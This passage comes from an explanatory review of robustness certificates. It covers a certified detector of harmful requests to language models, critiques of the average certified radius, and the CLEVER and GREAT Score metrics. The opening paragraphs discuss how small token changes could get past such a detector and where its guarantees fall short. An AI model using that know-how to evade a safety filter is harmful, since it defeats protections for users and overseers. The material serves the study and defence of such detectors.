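The detector still has a certified radius of 2 because Chen and colleagues set its threshold at 0.000046. A request counts as harmful if its smoothed score is above that threshold, so a fall from 0.995 to 0.005 doesn't change the decision. If the threshold were 0.1, a single changed token could defeat the certificate even for a request with a score just below 1. In the six configurations where they tested this threshold, the average radius dropped to zero for both masking and replacement.

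They chose the low threshold by checking that the detector did not flag ordinary prompts from a standard collection. They acknowledge that this check does not measure how many harmless requests the detector would flag in general use. Each certificate also required a million noisy copies. With 10,000 copies, the average radius in the same six configurations fell from about 1.6 to 1.4. Each certificate holds with 99 per cent confidence for one prompt, but the confidence that all 50 hold together could be as low as 50 per cent.

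The radius is small partly because a harmful request may depend on only a few words. If it depends on two, changing both may make it harmless, and a detector should then change its decision. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many words each request depended on and estimated that a sensible radius would average 2.12, so 2.02 is close to the limit. When they repeated each request five times in the same prompt, the estimate rose to 14.60, but the best certificates for a Llama-3 detector reached only 6.84. The guarantee therefore falls much further short of the sensible limit when a prompt is long.

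A larger radius can also come from ignoring the input. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues kept the first ten tokens of each prompt fixed and added noise to everything after them. With replacement noise, the average radius rose from 3.72 at β = 0.1 to 11.47 at β = 0.5. At β = 1 it was infinite, because the noise had destroyed everything the attacker could change, along with the rest of the user's request.

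### The average certified radius

A certified radius is a guarantee for one input. To compare models, researchers often average the radius over a test set, counting it as 0 for any input the smoothed model gets wrong. This average certified radius (ACR) equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, just as the mean smallest perturbation equals the area under the robustness-perturbation curve.

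Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it. They prove that a classifier which gives every input the same label can have an ACR as large as anyone likes. Noise never changes its answer, so the radius on each correctly labelled input grows with the number of noisy copies. For two equally common classes, they compare it with a classifier that is right on 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every input, using σ = 1 and 99.9 per cent confidence:

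| Noisy copies per input | ACR, same label for everything | ACR, right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies increases, even though the classifiers themselves stay the same. Above 200 copies, the useless classifier stays ahead. At the usual 100,000 copies, its ACR would be about 1.9, while the other classifier's ACR could never exceed 1.28.

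The reason is that the radius rises very steeply as p approaches 1. By Sun and colleagues' calculation, increasing p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the radius as increasing it from 0 to 0.76. A developer can therefore raise the ACR by making the model even surer of easy images and giving up on hard ones. Sun and colleagues did this deliberately. They dropped hard images during training, showed the model easy ones more often and chose noise that was especially likely to cause errors. The table compares the result on CIFAR-10 with ordinary noise training and with CAT-RS, the best earlier method by ACR, all at σ = 0.5:

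| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

Sun and colleagues' model has the highest ACR of the seven methods they compared, but the lowest accuracy at radius 0. Plain noise training has by far the lowest ACR of the three, yet it is the best choice for a user who expects perturbations of up to 0.25. It is clearly the worst for one who needs protection at 1.00. Sun and colleagues accept that newer methods have made real progress at large radii.

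Their criticism applies to seven of the 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that they reviewed. Those seven claimed the best results so far on the basis of ACR, without higher certified accuracy at every radius. They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii. To compare models tested with different numbers of noisy copies, they suggest publishing the whole distribution of p over the test set. Either kind of result would show that the classifier with only one label fails on half of the inputs.

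### CLEVER and GREAT Score

Other summaries resemble a certificate without proving a limit. CLEVER, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from the Lipschitz formula for a label, which divides the gap between two classes' scores by the maximum slope of that gap. It estimates this maximum, rather than proving a limit on it, by sampling points near the input, measuring the slope at each and applying extreme value theory. Li and colleagues point out that the result is not a certified radius.

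If the gap is 0.6 and the estimated maximum slope is 3, CLEVER gives 0.2. The sample may miss a narrow region with a much steeper slope, which could allow a smaller perturbation to change the label. For a model that rounds its inputs, the measured slope is usually zero, so the estimated safe distance is unlimited even if a tiny change can alter the label. CLEVER's estimate can therefore be above or below the true smallest perturbation, so it can't serve as either bound of the bracket.

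GREAT Score is an average over artificial images. An image generator produces pictures of known classes, and the classifier returns its confidence in each class. For each picture,

local score = √(π/2) × max(confidence in the correct class − highest other confidence, 0)

The constant is about 1.25, so confidences of 0.80 and 0.15 give a local score of 1.25 × (0.80 − 0.15), or about 0.81. GREAT Score is the mean of the local scores, and Li and colleagues present it as a certified lower bound on the mean ℓ2 perturbation needed to change a label.

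The proof doesn't support that claim. The formula amounts to dividing the gap by 0.80, taken as the score's maximum slope for any classifier. That limit holds when the score is averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which here is the generator's random input. But the proof applies the limit to changes in the finished picture, where the score isn't averaged.

As a counterexample, suppose a classifier looks at one pixel and is almost certain of class A if its value is above 0.50 and of class B if it is below. The generator produces pictures of A in which that pixel is 0.51 and pictures of B in which it is 0.49. The classifier is always right and almost certain, so its GREAT Score is about 1.25, yet changing the pixel by slightly more than 0.01 fools it on every picture.

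Li and colleagues checked the local scores against an attack on 20 pictures, and the attack always needed a perturbation larger than the score. But the attack may have missed smaller perturbations, so this check can't confirm the claim. Their calibrated version also shows the problem. It changes how the classifier's raw outputs become confidences, which raises one model's score from 0.124 to 1.116. But it doesn't change any predicted label, so the smallest perturbation that changes the model's label stays the same.

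GREAT Score may still be useful as a quick estimate for ranking models. It requires one pass through the classifier per picture and was roughly 800 to 2,000 times as fast as AutoAttack on 500 pictures. On 17 CIFAR-10 models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with RobustBench's, where 1 is perfect agreement. Calibration raised this to 0.90 but required attacking every model first, which removes much of the speed advantage. For five ImageNet models, the paper reports the correlation as both 0.8 and 0.9, and calculating it from the published scores gives 0.8.

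The method also works on services that return only confidence values. Li and colleagues tested six commercial and open-source systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and all six scored lower on generated faces with glasses than on those without. On the one system they also attacked, robust accuracy was 65.8 per cent with glasses and 89.0 per cent without. This supports the comparison between the two groups for that system, but neither group's score is a guaranteed safe distance.
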